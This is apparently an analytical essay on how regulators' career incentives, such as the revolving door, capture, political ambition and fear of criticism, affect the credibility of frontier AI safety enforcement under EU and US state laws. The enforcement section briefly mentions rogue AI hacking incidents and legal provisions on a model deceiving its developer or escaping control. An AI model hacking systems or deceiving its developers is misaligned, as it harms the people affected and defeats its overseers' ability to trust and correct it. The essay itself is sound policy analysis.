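# Career incentives of regulators and the credibility of frontier AI enforcement

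## What makes a threat of enforcement believable to an AI lab

Frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the few other companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2025 the European Union and several US states have placed safety rules on them, mostly duties to assess catastrophic risks, publish how they manage those risks and report serious incidents. Enforcers are the officials who investigate, decide or litigate cases under such rules, from agency heads to staff. Some will want a job at a lab or at a law firm that represents one. Others want promotion, another term or higher office. Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about how such ambitions affect regulation in finance, antitrust and other fields. The argument matters for AI because a lab deciding whether to obey a safety rule has to guess how enforcers will behave.

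The best-known worry is capture, a regulator's lasting tilt toward the interests of the industry it regulates. One suspected cause is the revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the firms it regulates, or their law firms. AI policy experts already move often between jobs in the field. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, lists the moves people made after finishing work on it: one contributor went to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another contributor to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under that law. None of them was enforcing the law at the time, but labs and governments are hiring from the same small pool of experts.

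The opposite worry is overreach, in which an enforcer seeking attention or advancement brings cases that the law or the evidence does not support. Capture and overreach do harm through missed violations, which are breaches that go unpunished, and wrongful enforcement, which is a penalty or a costly case against a firm that complied. Neither error proves a bad motive, since an honest agency will miss violations if it has too few staff and pursue compliant firms if it misunderstands the technology. Enforcement is credible when a lab expects the agency to punish violators and spare compliant firms often enough that the lab is better off complying.

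### Who can punish a frontier lab

The strongest powers belong to the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, and took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as an escalating sequence. Under Article 91 of the Act, the office can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on a model. If the documents are not enough, or if the Act's Scientific Panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. Under Article 93, the office can tell a provider to comply, to add safeguards or, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before going that far, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider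 then offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to an August 2026 alert from the law firm WSGR. The €15 million figure applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the 3% at more than €9 billion. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so the office cannot yet do much about those models.

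The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice for the office and keeps the formal powers, including fines, for cases where talking is not enough. Several decisions therefore usually lie between a breach and a penalty, and an official can let the matter drop at any of them.

In the United States, the binding rules on frontier AI come from the states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three that have enacted such laws: California, New York and Illinois. All three laws mainly target developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models above a training-compute threshold, which California and New York set at 10²⁶ operations.

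California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Under the law, labs design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check the claims. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, and the version Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 caps them at $1 million per violation. Newsom has since ordered officials to speed up a system of independent safety audits, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

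New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes how the act divides the work between two bodies. DIGIT, an office within the Department of Financial Services, registers large developers and oversees incident reporting. It can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The attorney general handles the larger cases and has set up a dedicated unit for them, which was still hiring in November.

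The final text of the act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, allows the attorney general to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Four kinds of conduct by a large developer qualify:

- failing to publish or send a required document;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its own compliance;
- failing to report a critical safety incident, normally within 72 hours;
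- departing from its own published safety framework.

Earlier versions of the bill set the two fines at $10 million and $30 million, according to a December 2025 comparison on the legal site Mondaq. The Illinois law, S.B. 315, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026), in *AI*, report that it gives the Illinois attorney general exclusive authority to seek up to $3 million per violation, and that it was the first state law to require an annual audit by an independent third party.

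The federal government relies mainly on voluntary testing. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give agencies access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release and expressly creates no mandatory licence or permit. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models but has no power to penalise anyone. Congress could still weaken the state laws. A bipartisan House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The sponsors have not formally introduced it, but a lab planning for 2027 cannot be sure that every state duty will survive.

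These laws also don't cover everything that might alarm the public, and the enforcer's character makes no difference when a lab's conduct breaks no rule. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hacking incident. New York's definitions leave similar gaps. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although the act separately covers harm from a catastrophe and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

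### When complying pays

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the founding paper in the economics of law enforcement, treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the expected punishment, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Ivan Png's *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (1986) allowed for courts that sometimes miss offenders and sometimes punish people who obeyed the law. People who obey then face an expected punishment too, so their incentive to obey depends on how much more likely they are to be punished if they break the law.

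Suppose that a lab gains G by breaking a rule, for instance by cutting short its safety tests and releasing a model sooner. It pays a penalty F with probability p if it violates the rule, and with probability q if it complies. On average, violating is worth G − pF to the lab and complying is worth −qF. The lab complies when complying is worth at least as much:

−qF ≥ G − pF, which rearranges to **(p − q)F ≥ G**.

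The left-hand side is the deterrent. The chance of a missed violation is 1 − p and the chance of wrongful enforcement is q, so an extra percentage point of either error reduces the deterrent by the same amount.

In this example, G is €200 million and F is €600 million, the EU ceiling for a lab with an annual turnover of €20 billion. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Enforcer | p | q | Violating is worth | Complying is worth | Deterrent | The lab |
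|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.5 | 0.05 | −€100m | −€30m | €270m | complies |
| Captured | 0.2 | 0.05 | +€80m | −€30m | €90m | violates |
| Overreaching | 0.6 | 0.35 | −€160m | −€210m | €150m | violates |

The captured enforcer fails to deter because it rarely punishes violators. The overreaching enforcer catches violators more often than the accurate one does, yet the lab is still €50 million better off breaking the rule than complying. Complying means forgoing the full €200 million gain, and it gives little protection because this enforcer often punishes compliant labs too. Since the lab loses heavily either way, it might keep the model out of that market. A government that replaces a timid regulator with a reckless one could therefore end up with fewer products and no more compliance.

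Could a bigger fine make up for a bad enforcer? In Becker's framework a higher F can stand in for a lower p. With these numbers the captured enforcer would need a fine of about €1.33 billion to secure compliance, and the overreaching one would need €800 million. But the larger fine also falls on labs that did nothing wrong. At €800 million the overreaching enforcer would cost a compliant lab €280 million on average. (All this assumes that guilty and innocent labs pay the same F. If courts cut the fine in weak cases, overreach does less harm.)

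The law also caps F, and the cap is very low in the American states. A $3 million fine could deter only violations worth $3 million or less to the lab, even if the enforcer caught every violation and never made a mistake. With the accurate enforcer's probabilities, that limit falls to $1.35 million. This may be enough for some duties, since a transparency report costs little to publish. It looks far too small to deter a lab from departing from its safety framework to release a model a few weeks early, since a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion takes in about €55 million a day. An attorney general might count several violations in a single episode, but New York courts have not yet had to decide how to count them. Considering fines alone, the enforcer's incentives therefore matter much more in the EU than in New York or California.

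### What the condition leaves out

This calculation omits delay. The lab collects G now but pays F later, perhaps much later. Draft EU rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart the clock, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A lab that discounts the future at 10% a year values a €600 million fine five years away at about €373 million. The accurate enforcer's deterrent then drops from €270 million to €168 million, and the lab violates. Growth has the opposite effect if the Commission measures turnover in the year before its decision, because a lab whose turnover has doubled then faces double the maximum fine.

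An order to withdraw a model could cost a lab more than any fine. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, publicly raised the possibility of restricting or recalling models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A lab with €20 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from Europe, would lose about €670 million if it couldn't sell there for two months, while the maximum fine would be €600 million. But officials who take a popular product offline have to answer to its users, and probably to the American government. A lab may reasonably guess that such an order is very unlikely for anything short of a disaster.

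Reputational damage is harder to estimate than a fine. A lab publicly found to have misled people about catastrophic risk could lose customers, staff and investors, and under the state laws this probably outweighs the fine. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission opened early proceedings against X, TikTok, Meta and others and fined none of them in the first year, but Christoph says the investigations led platforms that might have treated the law as a formality to take it more seriously. Christoph offers no measurement to support this judgment, though it fits how companies usually talk about investigations. Bad publicity also tends to come with the accusation, before anyone has established the facts, so it makes wrongful enforcement more harmful too.

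Finally, the condition treats p and q as known, but a lab can act only on its beliefs about them. Frontier AI labs have very little evidence on which to base those beliefs. The AI Office has had its powers for four months and sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while New York and Illinois have not started. Christoph expects the office's early choices to set expectations for years, especially whether it requests information routinely or waits for something to go wrong, and whether its dialogues end in binding commitments or vague assurances. The office's preference for dialogue may clear up misunderstandings before they turn into wrongful penalties, which lowers q, or it may teach labs that a violation leads only to a meeting.

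If a regulator has no enforcement record to study, a lab will look at who runs the agency, who can dismiss them, and where they might want to work next.

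## How a future industry job could soften or sharpen enforcement

Suppose an investigator at the AI Office has good evidence that a lab skipped a required safety test, and she expects to leave government within two years for a better-paid job. On the quid pro quo view, she will go easy on the lab because it or its law firm might hire her. On the skill view, which economists also call the "human capital" or "regulatory schooling" hypothesis, she will press harder because employers pay for people who know the rules and have shown that they can win. Both views assume she is equally self-interested, but they differ on what her next employer is looking for.

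### Why an industry would reward its regulators

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries generally seek out regulation and that it mainly serves them. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and enforce fixed prices, none of which firms can do alone. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Voters rarely stop this because each of them loses too little to follow the issue. Stigler put the cost of America's oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more, but an ordinary motorist had far less reason to study the quotas than the refiners did. In return, the industry gives politicians votes and resources.

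Later jobs play only a small part in Stigler's article on economic regulation, which never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler did suggest that so many politicians are lawyers because a company can send business to a congressman's law firm but would have to bribe a doctor. ProMarket (2021) reads the theory more broadly and counts "employment in the political afterlife" among the industry's means of payment, which seems a fair extension. Economists of the time often complained that the Interstate Commerce Commission favoured the railways. Stigler thought this made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that reformers who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than their services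 to the carriers.

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), the working paper behind their well-known 1991 article, models how an official could favour a firm by withholding information. In the model, a monopoly knows whether its costs are low or high, and an agency investigates and sometimes finds out. Congress relies on the agency's report to decide what to pay the firm. If costs are low and Congress doesn't know it, the firm can pose as a high-cost producer and keep the difference. The agency can't forge evidence, but it can hide evidence by reporting that its search found nothing.

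A low-cost firm would therefore like to reward the agency for keeping quiet. Laffont and Tirole list several possible rewards, including cash bribes, friendships, campaign money for the agency's political patrons and refraining from public criticism. They think bribes are uncommon and call the hope of a later job with the firm or its lawyers "more pervasive". They quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who warned that a procurement officer who was too tough on contractors might hurt his chances of a second career after retirement.

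These rewards are wasteful. A favour worth $1 to the official costs the firm more than that, say $(1 + λ), because the parties have to hide it or because the official would rather have had the cash. If the firm gains R from the official's silence, the most it can offer is a benefit worth R/(1 + λ) to her. Congress can keep her honest by paying her at least as much for coming forward:

**bonus for reporting ≥ R/(1 + λ)**

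For a lab that has broken a safety rule, R is roughly the fine it would escape. Take the €600 million fine from the earlier example, and suppose that every euro of benefit to the official costs the lab three. The government would have to promise her €200 million for reporting what she found, which no government will do. In the model, Congress can also lower the stakes by regulating less ambitiously, so that the firm has less to hide. With a safety rule this would mean a smaller fine, which would weaken the deterrent as well as the temptation. The remaining option is to raise λ by making favours harder to deliver, which restrictions on later jobs attempt to do.

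In the model, Congress designs its rules so that no favours are exchanged in the end. An inspector looking for crooked deals would find none, but the damage would still occur as weaker regulation. The agency can hide evidence but can't invent it, so the model can account for missed violations but not wrongful enforcement.

### Favours without a deal

The economist Elise Brezis doubts that bribery explains much of the movement between agencies and firms. In *Regulating the revolving door of regulators* (2023), she points out that trading leniency for a job is illegal in most countries, and that it would be odd for a corrupt official to wait until the end of her term for the reward. A firm can put more pressure on a regulator by threatening her reputation for competence.

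The objection works well against explicit deals but less well against the arrangement that Brezis and Weiss (1997) described. A firm offers former regulators jobs that pay more than they could earn elsewhere, and the excess is an "implicit bribe". A higher government salary does not cancel it, they note, because the official receives her salary whatever she decides. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models officials who can see whom the industry has hired before and how those people behaved in office. If a firm failed to reward a lenient official, her successors would learn not to expect a reward for leniency, so the firm has a reason to hire her even if it never promised to. Whistleblower protection and scrutiny of meetings do little against this, because there is no incriminating conversation to report.

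An official might also lean towards the industry without thinking about future jobs. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) tries to explain why, in the two decades before 2007, American bank regulators adopted so many policies that the banks wanted, often over loud opposition. Kwak thinks many of the regulators sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public, and the chapter offers three mechanisms by which they might have come to believe it.

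Regulators who identify with the industry may favour it, since people trust and favour members of their own group, even when an experimenter has formed the groups at random. When many people move between regulators and industry, regulators and lobbyists are largely the same people at different points in their careers. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff who were setting up the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An employee of the bank's existing regulator told a bank executive, "No, I'm one of you," when the executive mistook him for one of the visitors and introduced himself.

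People defer to those with higher status, even on matters where status is irrelevant. In one experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for doing well on a trivia quiz, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and several Nobel laureates agreed with them. A regulator who couldn't follow the mathematics of a bank's risk model had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a new theory that famous economists supported.

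Relationships can soften enforcement because it is harder to hurt someone you will see again next week. Kwak cites a study in which supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the speed of the colleagues who stood behind them and could watch them work, but only if their shifts overlapped enough. Banks have the resources to meet with the regulator every week. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the US derivatives regulator, estimated that more than 90% of its 475 meetings over the previous five months had been with large institutions or corporations.

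If Kwak is right, the revolving door affects even officials who would never take an industry job themselves, because their friends and former colleagues have taken one. Kwak expects the effect to grow as issues become more complex and agencies have less capacity to study them, and frontier AI fits that description at least as well as structured finance did. An agency could also be biased against industry. The Environmental Protection Agency attracts people who already care about the environment, and some critics say environmental groups have captured it. An AI safety agency that recruited mainly from the labs' critics could have the same problem.

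The theory's weakness is that it is very hard to test. Regulators always have respectable reasons for what they do, and nobody can know what they would have decided without the friendships. Kwak (2016) fully concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*.

Campaign groups tend to combine the arguments about jobs and culture. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog, cited the case of Robert Khuzami, who had run enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and had called the revolving door a "myth". According to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, Khuzami then took a job at Kirkland & Ellis, which represents clients before the SEC, for a reported $5 million a year or more. Khuzami replied that nobody trying to please the industry would have reorganised the division and brought a record number of cases, and he cited an academic study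 of SEC lawyers' careers in support. POGO answered that the revolving door shapes the "culture and ethos" of the whole agency in ways that such studies can't easily measure. The Revolving Door Project, another American group, also monitors people entering government, and has been "extremely critical" of Larry Summers, who directed President Obama's National Economic Council, over conflicts of interest. Dieter Zinnbauer of Transparency International concluded that the weight of the evidence points to a serious problem with the revolving door in general, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Corruption and the Revolving Door* (2014).

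### Why ambition might make enforcers tougher

Khuzami's defence has academic support. The law professor David Zaring argues in *Against Being Against the Revolving Door* that critics greatly overstate how much the revolving door explains, especially in law enforcement. He says most officials have plenty of reasons to do a good job, and that doing so may even raise their later earnings. A lawyer writing on JD Supra said more bluntly that a government lawyer who wants to be rich one day ought to be a really effective one.

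Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, models a regulator who would like the regulated firm to hire her and finds two reasons why the public might benefit. The knowledge that makes her attractive to the industry may also make her better at regulating it. And if the firm can't observe her ability directly, she may regulate more aggressively to demonstrate it. Che also finds that even the chance of a corrupt bargain can help. A regulator who hopes to sell her silence must first find something the firm wants hidden, so she monitors harder, and some of the bargains then fall through and leave the government with the evidence.

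That last argument is ingenious, but no legislature should design an agency around it, because it depends on how often the bargains fail.

 

*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) finds that the prospect of regulators later working in industry can also encourage firms to invest. It studies public utilities, where a regulator can hold down a company's prices after the company has sunk money into a plant. If managers and regulators serve short terms that begin and end together, neither side can reward or punish the other for long, so the firm has little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and the prospect of later jobs can support cooperation, because each side can respond to what the other did before. This argument transfers poorly to AI safety, because a utility regulator wants the company to build power stations, whereas the cooperation a lab would most like from a safety enforcer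 may be leniency.

The economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi proposed the theory of "regulatory schooling" after studying the careers of more than 35,000 American bank regulators. In *Why regulators should go to work on Wall Street*, Pathe (2014) explains that, under this theory, people join an agency when regulation is active to learn the rules, then leave for the banks when enforcement makes that knowledge valuable. A bank facing an inspection wants someone who knows what the inspectors look for.

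Knowledge of the rules is worth more when the rules are hard to understand. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi accept that the prospect of a bank job may encourage regulators to write more complicated rules. Brezis describes officials who build up "bureaucratic capital", meaning needless regulations, knowledge of the loopholes in them, and contacts among the staff who will stay behind. In Brezis's model, a firm gains from hiring such an official only if she has more of this capital than the people its rivals hire. If every firm hires an official with the same amount, they all pay for the hire and none gains an advantage. Complexity can also damage enforcement directly, because a lab that can't work out what a rule requires may break it while trying to obey.

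Defenders of the revolving door also argue that it helps agencies attract and keep able people. Sheila Bair, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, wanted regulation to be a lifelong career and called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated. She later became a director of the Spanish bank Santander. Seru thinks closing the revolving door would be devastating, because agencies already struggle to keep their best people and would be left with rules but nobody skilled enough to apply them. Brezis agrees that the prospect of a well-paid second career draws able people into badly paid public jobs, and so would tolerate some bureaucratic capital.

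### One enforcer, two kinds of employer

The two views are easier to reconcile than their supporters' disagreement suggests. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Revolving Doors and Corruption* (2014), discussing Che, argues that the effect depends on which official acts improve a person's job prospects in a given setting. A tough case raises the salary that an employer seeking skill will offer but lowers the offer from the firm under investigation, so the net effect depends on who else is hiring.

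Suppose that an enforcer earns €100,000 a year and has a solid case against Lab A, which she can press or quietly drop. If she drops it, outside employers will value her work at €300,000 a year. If she presses it and wins, she proves her skill and the figure rises to €400,000, except at Lab A, which will no longer hire her. When she comes to leave, each possible employer has an even chance of having a vacancy. If two or more have one, they bid against each other until her salary reaches her full value. If only one does, it need barely beat her government salary, so she gets about €100,000. If none does, she stays where she is. Her expected salary is then:

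**€100,000 + (chance of at least two bidders) × (her value − €100,000)**

If the regulator's possible employers are Lab A and twenty law firms, at least two employers will almost certainly have a vacancy, whether or not Lab A is counted. She can therefore expect €300,000 if she drops the case and €400,000 if she wins it.

Without the law firms, Labs A, B and C are the only bidders. If she drops the case, all three might want her, the chance that at least two have a vacancy is one half, and her expected salary is €200,000. If she wins the case, only B and C might want her, and the chance that both have a vacancy is one quarter. Her expected salary falls to €175,000, even though B and C value her skill as much as the law firms did.

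| Possible employers | Drops the case | Wins the case | Reward for toughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A and 20 law firms | €300,000 | €400,000 | +€100,000 |
| Labs A, B and C | €200,000 | €175,000 | −€25,000 |

Losing one bidder out of twenty-one costs her nothing, but losing one out of three halves her chance of a bidding contest. These numbers are invented, and changing them can change the result. A fourth employer that behaved like B and C would make toughness pay again, by €12,500 a year. If B and C shunned her too, perhaps because a ruling against Lab A set a precedent that bound them, she would stay on €100,000 after a tough case, and toughness would cost her €100,000 a year.

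Twenty law firms also do not always compete independently to hire a former regulator. A firm that earns much of its income from Lab A may hesitate to hire the person who fined Lab A. If most firms that want AI specialists depend on the same three clients, the legal market could resemble the second row of the table more than the first.

A crowded job market also doesn't protect against an implicit bribe. If the enforcer could count on Lab A to pay her more than €400,000 a year for dropping the case, she would do better by dropping it, even with twenty law firms bidding for her. The lab stands to lose up to €600 million, so the extra salary would be trivial to it. But it can't lawfully make the offer, and she would have to trust an understanding that neither of them can mention.

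Law firms pay for a record of winning, but outsiders may find it hard to tell a deserved win from a settlement that a compliant lab accepted to avoid years of litigation. An enforcer building a reputation might therefore pursue innocent labs as well as guilty ones, raising q along with p in the earlier deterrence condition. This may be why people with opposite fears can want the same remedy. Global Anticorruption Blog contrasts two critics of the revolving door, one worried that future jobs make officials lenient and the other, Mike Koehler, worried about overzealous enforcement of America's foreign bribery law. Koehler wanted to bar former government lawyers from related defence and compliance work for five years.

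### Where the predictions differ

Researchers can't observe motives, but they can check whether officials behave as each view would lead one to expect.

| What to look at | If enforcers trade leniency for jobs | If employers pay for skill |
|---|---|---|
| Toughness before departure | People who later leave are softer than those who stay | They are tougher |
| Treatment of the eventual employer | Softer than their treatment of other firms | No softer, perhaps tougher |
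| Departures during heavy enforcement | Fewer | More |

The most natural measure is how tough regulators are before they leave, but it is easy to misread. In an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the accounting researcher Ed deHaan warns that SEC lawyers planning to leave may have chosen the cases that looked easiest to win, or decided against prosecuting certain companies. Their results would then look tough even though they had avoided the hard cases. As the two-employer example suggests, a result from an agency whose staff mostly join law firms also may not hold for one whose staff mostly join the companies they regulate.

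A sharper test compares an official's treatment of her eventual employer with her treatment of other companies, which holds her ability constant. It can also reveal both incentives in the same person. Elisabeth Kempf found that credit-rating analysts who left for investment banks were more accurate than their peers overall but less accurate about the firms that later hired them. But a soft decision followed by a job doesn't prove that one was given in exchange for the other. Ben Lourie, who studied stock analysts, points out that a company has little reason to hire someone with a low opinion of it. The favourable opinion may have been honest and have come before any prospect of a job.

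The timing of departures is the weakest of the three tests. According to Pathe, the reasoning is that officials hoping to trade favours would not move to a bank just as the government was about to crack down. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found more movement in both directions when enforcement was intense, and took this as support for the schooling hypothesis. But a firm also gains most from a friendly official when enforcement is heavy, so trading favours could produce the same pattern.

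Cultural capture doesn't fit into the table. If a whole agency has absorbed the industry's outlook, the people who leave and the people who stay will be equally lenient, so comparing them will show no difference, however lenient they are. To detect cultural capture, researchers would have to compare the agency with one that applies similar rules but has fewer ties to the industry.

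## Other pressures on enforcers: ambition, fear of criticism and political control

Many enforcers will never want to work for a lab or its lawyers. A state attorney general may instead hope to become governor, and a career official may mostly want to retire without a scandal. Both may also have less freedom than outsiders imagine, because politicians define their powers and set their budgets.

### Ambition and the famous defendant

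Voters in 43 American states elect their attorney general, and the office often leads to a higher one. The Durango Herald reported during the 2026 campaign that ten sitting governors had gone directly from attorney general to governor, and that at least six attorneys general were running for governor. Technology companies and others donated to that year's races for attorney general. Chip Roy, a Texas congressman, gave up a very safe seat to run in the Republican primary for state attorney general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Donors turn their attention to top cop races in midterms* (2026).

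Critics of these officials worry that a lawsuit pays off politically on the day of the press conference, long before a court decides whether it had any merit. Suppose that an attorney general is considering a case against a famous lab. Announcing it is worth 10 points to her career, on whatever scale she uses. Winning would add 20 and losing would cost her 60. But the courts may take four years, and by then she may be governor, so only a share *s* of the eventual result will affect her. If her chance of winning is π, filing is worth:

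**10 + s × [20π − 60(1 − π)]**

A case against an obscure company has no publicity value, so that value is 0 instead of 10. The table uses a 30% chance of winning for a weak case and 90% for a strong one.

| Case | She bears the full result (s = 1) | She bears a fifth of it (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, famous defendant | −26 | +2.8 |
| Strong, obscure defendant | +12 | +2.4 |
| Strong, famous defendant | +22 | +12.4 |

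In this example, which uses invented numbers, an official who would still be in the job when the case was decided would never file the weak case against the famous lab, but one who expects to have left by then will file it. She will even slightly prefer it to a strong case against a little-known company. She would still much prefer a strong case against a famous lab, so ambition does not make her indifferent to the evidence. The danger arises when a famous company is in the news and the evidence against it is weak. The company may also settle just to end the headlines, which would give her a second press conference without a judge ever ruling on the evidence.

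Eliot Spitzer is the usual example. As attorney general of New York from 1999 to 2006, he investigated Wall Street analysts who recommended shares to the public while disparaging them in private emails, and in 2003 ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle with state and federal regulators. In 2004 Spitzer sued Richard Grasso, the former head of the New York Stock Exchange, over a pay package of roughly $140 million. A trial judge sided largely with Spitzer in October 2006, and voters elected him governor the next month. Appeal courts then threw out the claims against Grasso, the last of them in July 2008, after Spitzer had left the governorship, so the defeat did not hurt him at the polls. But the analyst cases exposed real misconduct that federal regulators had been slow to pursue, and a less ambitious attorney general probably would not have taken on ten investment banks.

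*When is AG Short for Aspiring Governor?* (Provost 2010) found that state attorneys general who are active in multistate lawsuits, in which several states sue a company together, are also likely to run for higher office. *Antitrust Law and Distributive Politics in the American States*, also by Provost, argues that elected attorneys general are drawn to large, wealthy defendants because these offer the biggest settlements for constituents. *Antitrust Enforcement by State Attorneys General*, which covers all state antitrust actions between 1990 and 2008, reports that enforcement appears to follow the electoral calendar, more strongly under some states' institutions than others.

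These findings show that ambition and enforcement are correlated, but not that ambition produces bad cases. An energetic lawyer might both sue more companies and run for more offices. An election might prompt an official to pursue a good case that would otherwise have been neglected. To demonstrate overreach, researchers would need to show that ambitious officials lose more often, or that they extract settlements from firms that did nothing wrong.

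The same caution applies to the most prominent state lawsuit against a frontier lab. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. Critics of showy enforcement could point to the title of the California Department of Justice's press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). But Bonta filed 13 days after that month's elections, too late for the publicity to win votes in them. An official without ambitions might have brought the same case, and its merits depend on what OpenAI did.

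### Rewarding the number of cases

Appointed enforcers also need results to announce. The SEC publishes its annual enforcement results every October. For fiscal 2014 it reported 755 enforcement actions and $4.16 billion in monetary penalties, both records. The law professor Urska Velikonja reviewed fifteen years of SEC enforcement actions, 9,679 in all according to The Intercept (2015), and concluded that the apparent growth came mostly from how the agency counted.

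When the SEC wins a fraud case against a broker, it often opens a second proceeding to bar the broker from the industry and counts that as another enforcement action. *Reporting Agency Performance* (Velikonja, 2016) found that such repeat proceedings had grown from 23% to 34% of the total. Without them, enforcement was flat between 2002 and 2014. The SEC's penalty figures also included fines that defendants paid to other bodies and fines that the SEC had waived because the defendant couldn't pay. An International Monetary Fund assessment credited the agency with 144 cases about securities offerings in fiscal 2010, but 69 of them were follow-ups to earlier cases.

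Velikonja argues that this bad arithmetic affects which cases the SEC brings. The SEC cites its totals when it asks Congress for money, and several statutes allow Congress to cut the budget of an agency that misses its targets. The surest way to keep the total rising is to bring cases that are quick to prove, and over the period the SEC shifted towards strict-liability violations, which it can prove without showing that the defendant intended any wrong. Velikonja quotes Jonathan Katz, a former secretary of the SEC, who said that when an agency also judges its staff by faulty measures, "it rewards the wrong people for the wrong actions."

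Velikonja thinks other agencies report worse figures. The US derivatives regulator claimed to cooperate with criminal prosecutors and other agencies in 100% of its investigations, but it counted only the cases it had referred to them.

Insurance Journal's *Study Alleges SEC Inflates Enforcement Statistics* (2015) reported that Andrew Ceresney, then the SEC's enforcement director, disagreed with several observations in the draft study. GAO, the congressional audit office, later recommended that the SEC write down its procedures for compiling and checking the statistics, and the SEC agreed. That should make the numbers more consistent, but it doesn't change the incentive. Velikonja wants Congress to stop threatening budgets over yearly fluctuations and to let someone outside the agency choose the measures.

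An AI enforcer under pressure to bring many cases would have easy ones to choose from. Under New York's RAISE Act, proving that a disclosure statement was late takes an afternoon. Showing that a lab departed from its own safety framework could occupy several lawyers and engineers for a year, and would still count as only one case. A lab facing such an agency would file its paperwork on time and worry much less about its other obligations.

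### Fear of criticism

In 1972 the economist George Hilton suggested that utility regulators set policy to minimise complaints from the companies they regulate. He called this "minimal squawk" behaviour and attributed it to regulators' hopes of a job in the industry. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) showed that regulators could try to avoid complaints even without that hope. In Leaver's model, regulators cannot be bribed and want to do a good job, but they also care what their peers and future employers think of them.

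The model works as follows.

1. A utility's costs are either low or high, with equal probability, and only the utility knows which. If they are low, the regulator ought to be tough and open a review to cut its prices. If they are high, she ought to be generous and leave it alone.
2. The regulator gets an imperfect signal of the costs. An able regulator's signal is right more often than a less able one's. She knows how able she is, but nobody else does.
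3. Before she decides, the utility lets it be known when it will speak up. Its best policy is to expose tough decisions that turn out to be wrong and to say nothing about generous ones.
4. Outsiders see her decision and whatever the utility reveals, and then judge how likely she is to be able.

The third step creates the bias. Outsiders learn whether a tough decision was right, but they don't find out when a decision was too lenient, because the only party that knows has just benefited from it.

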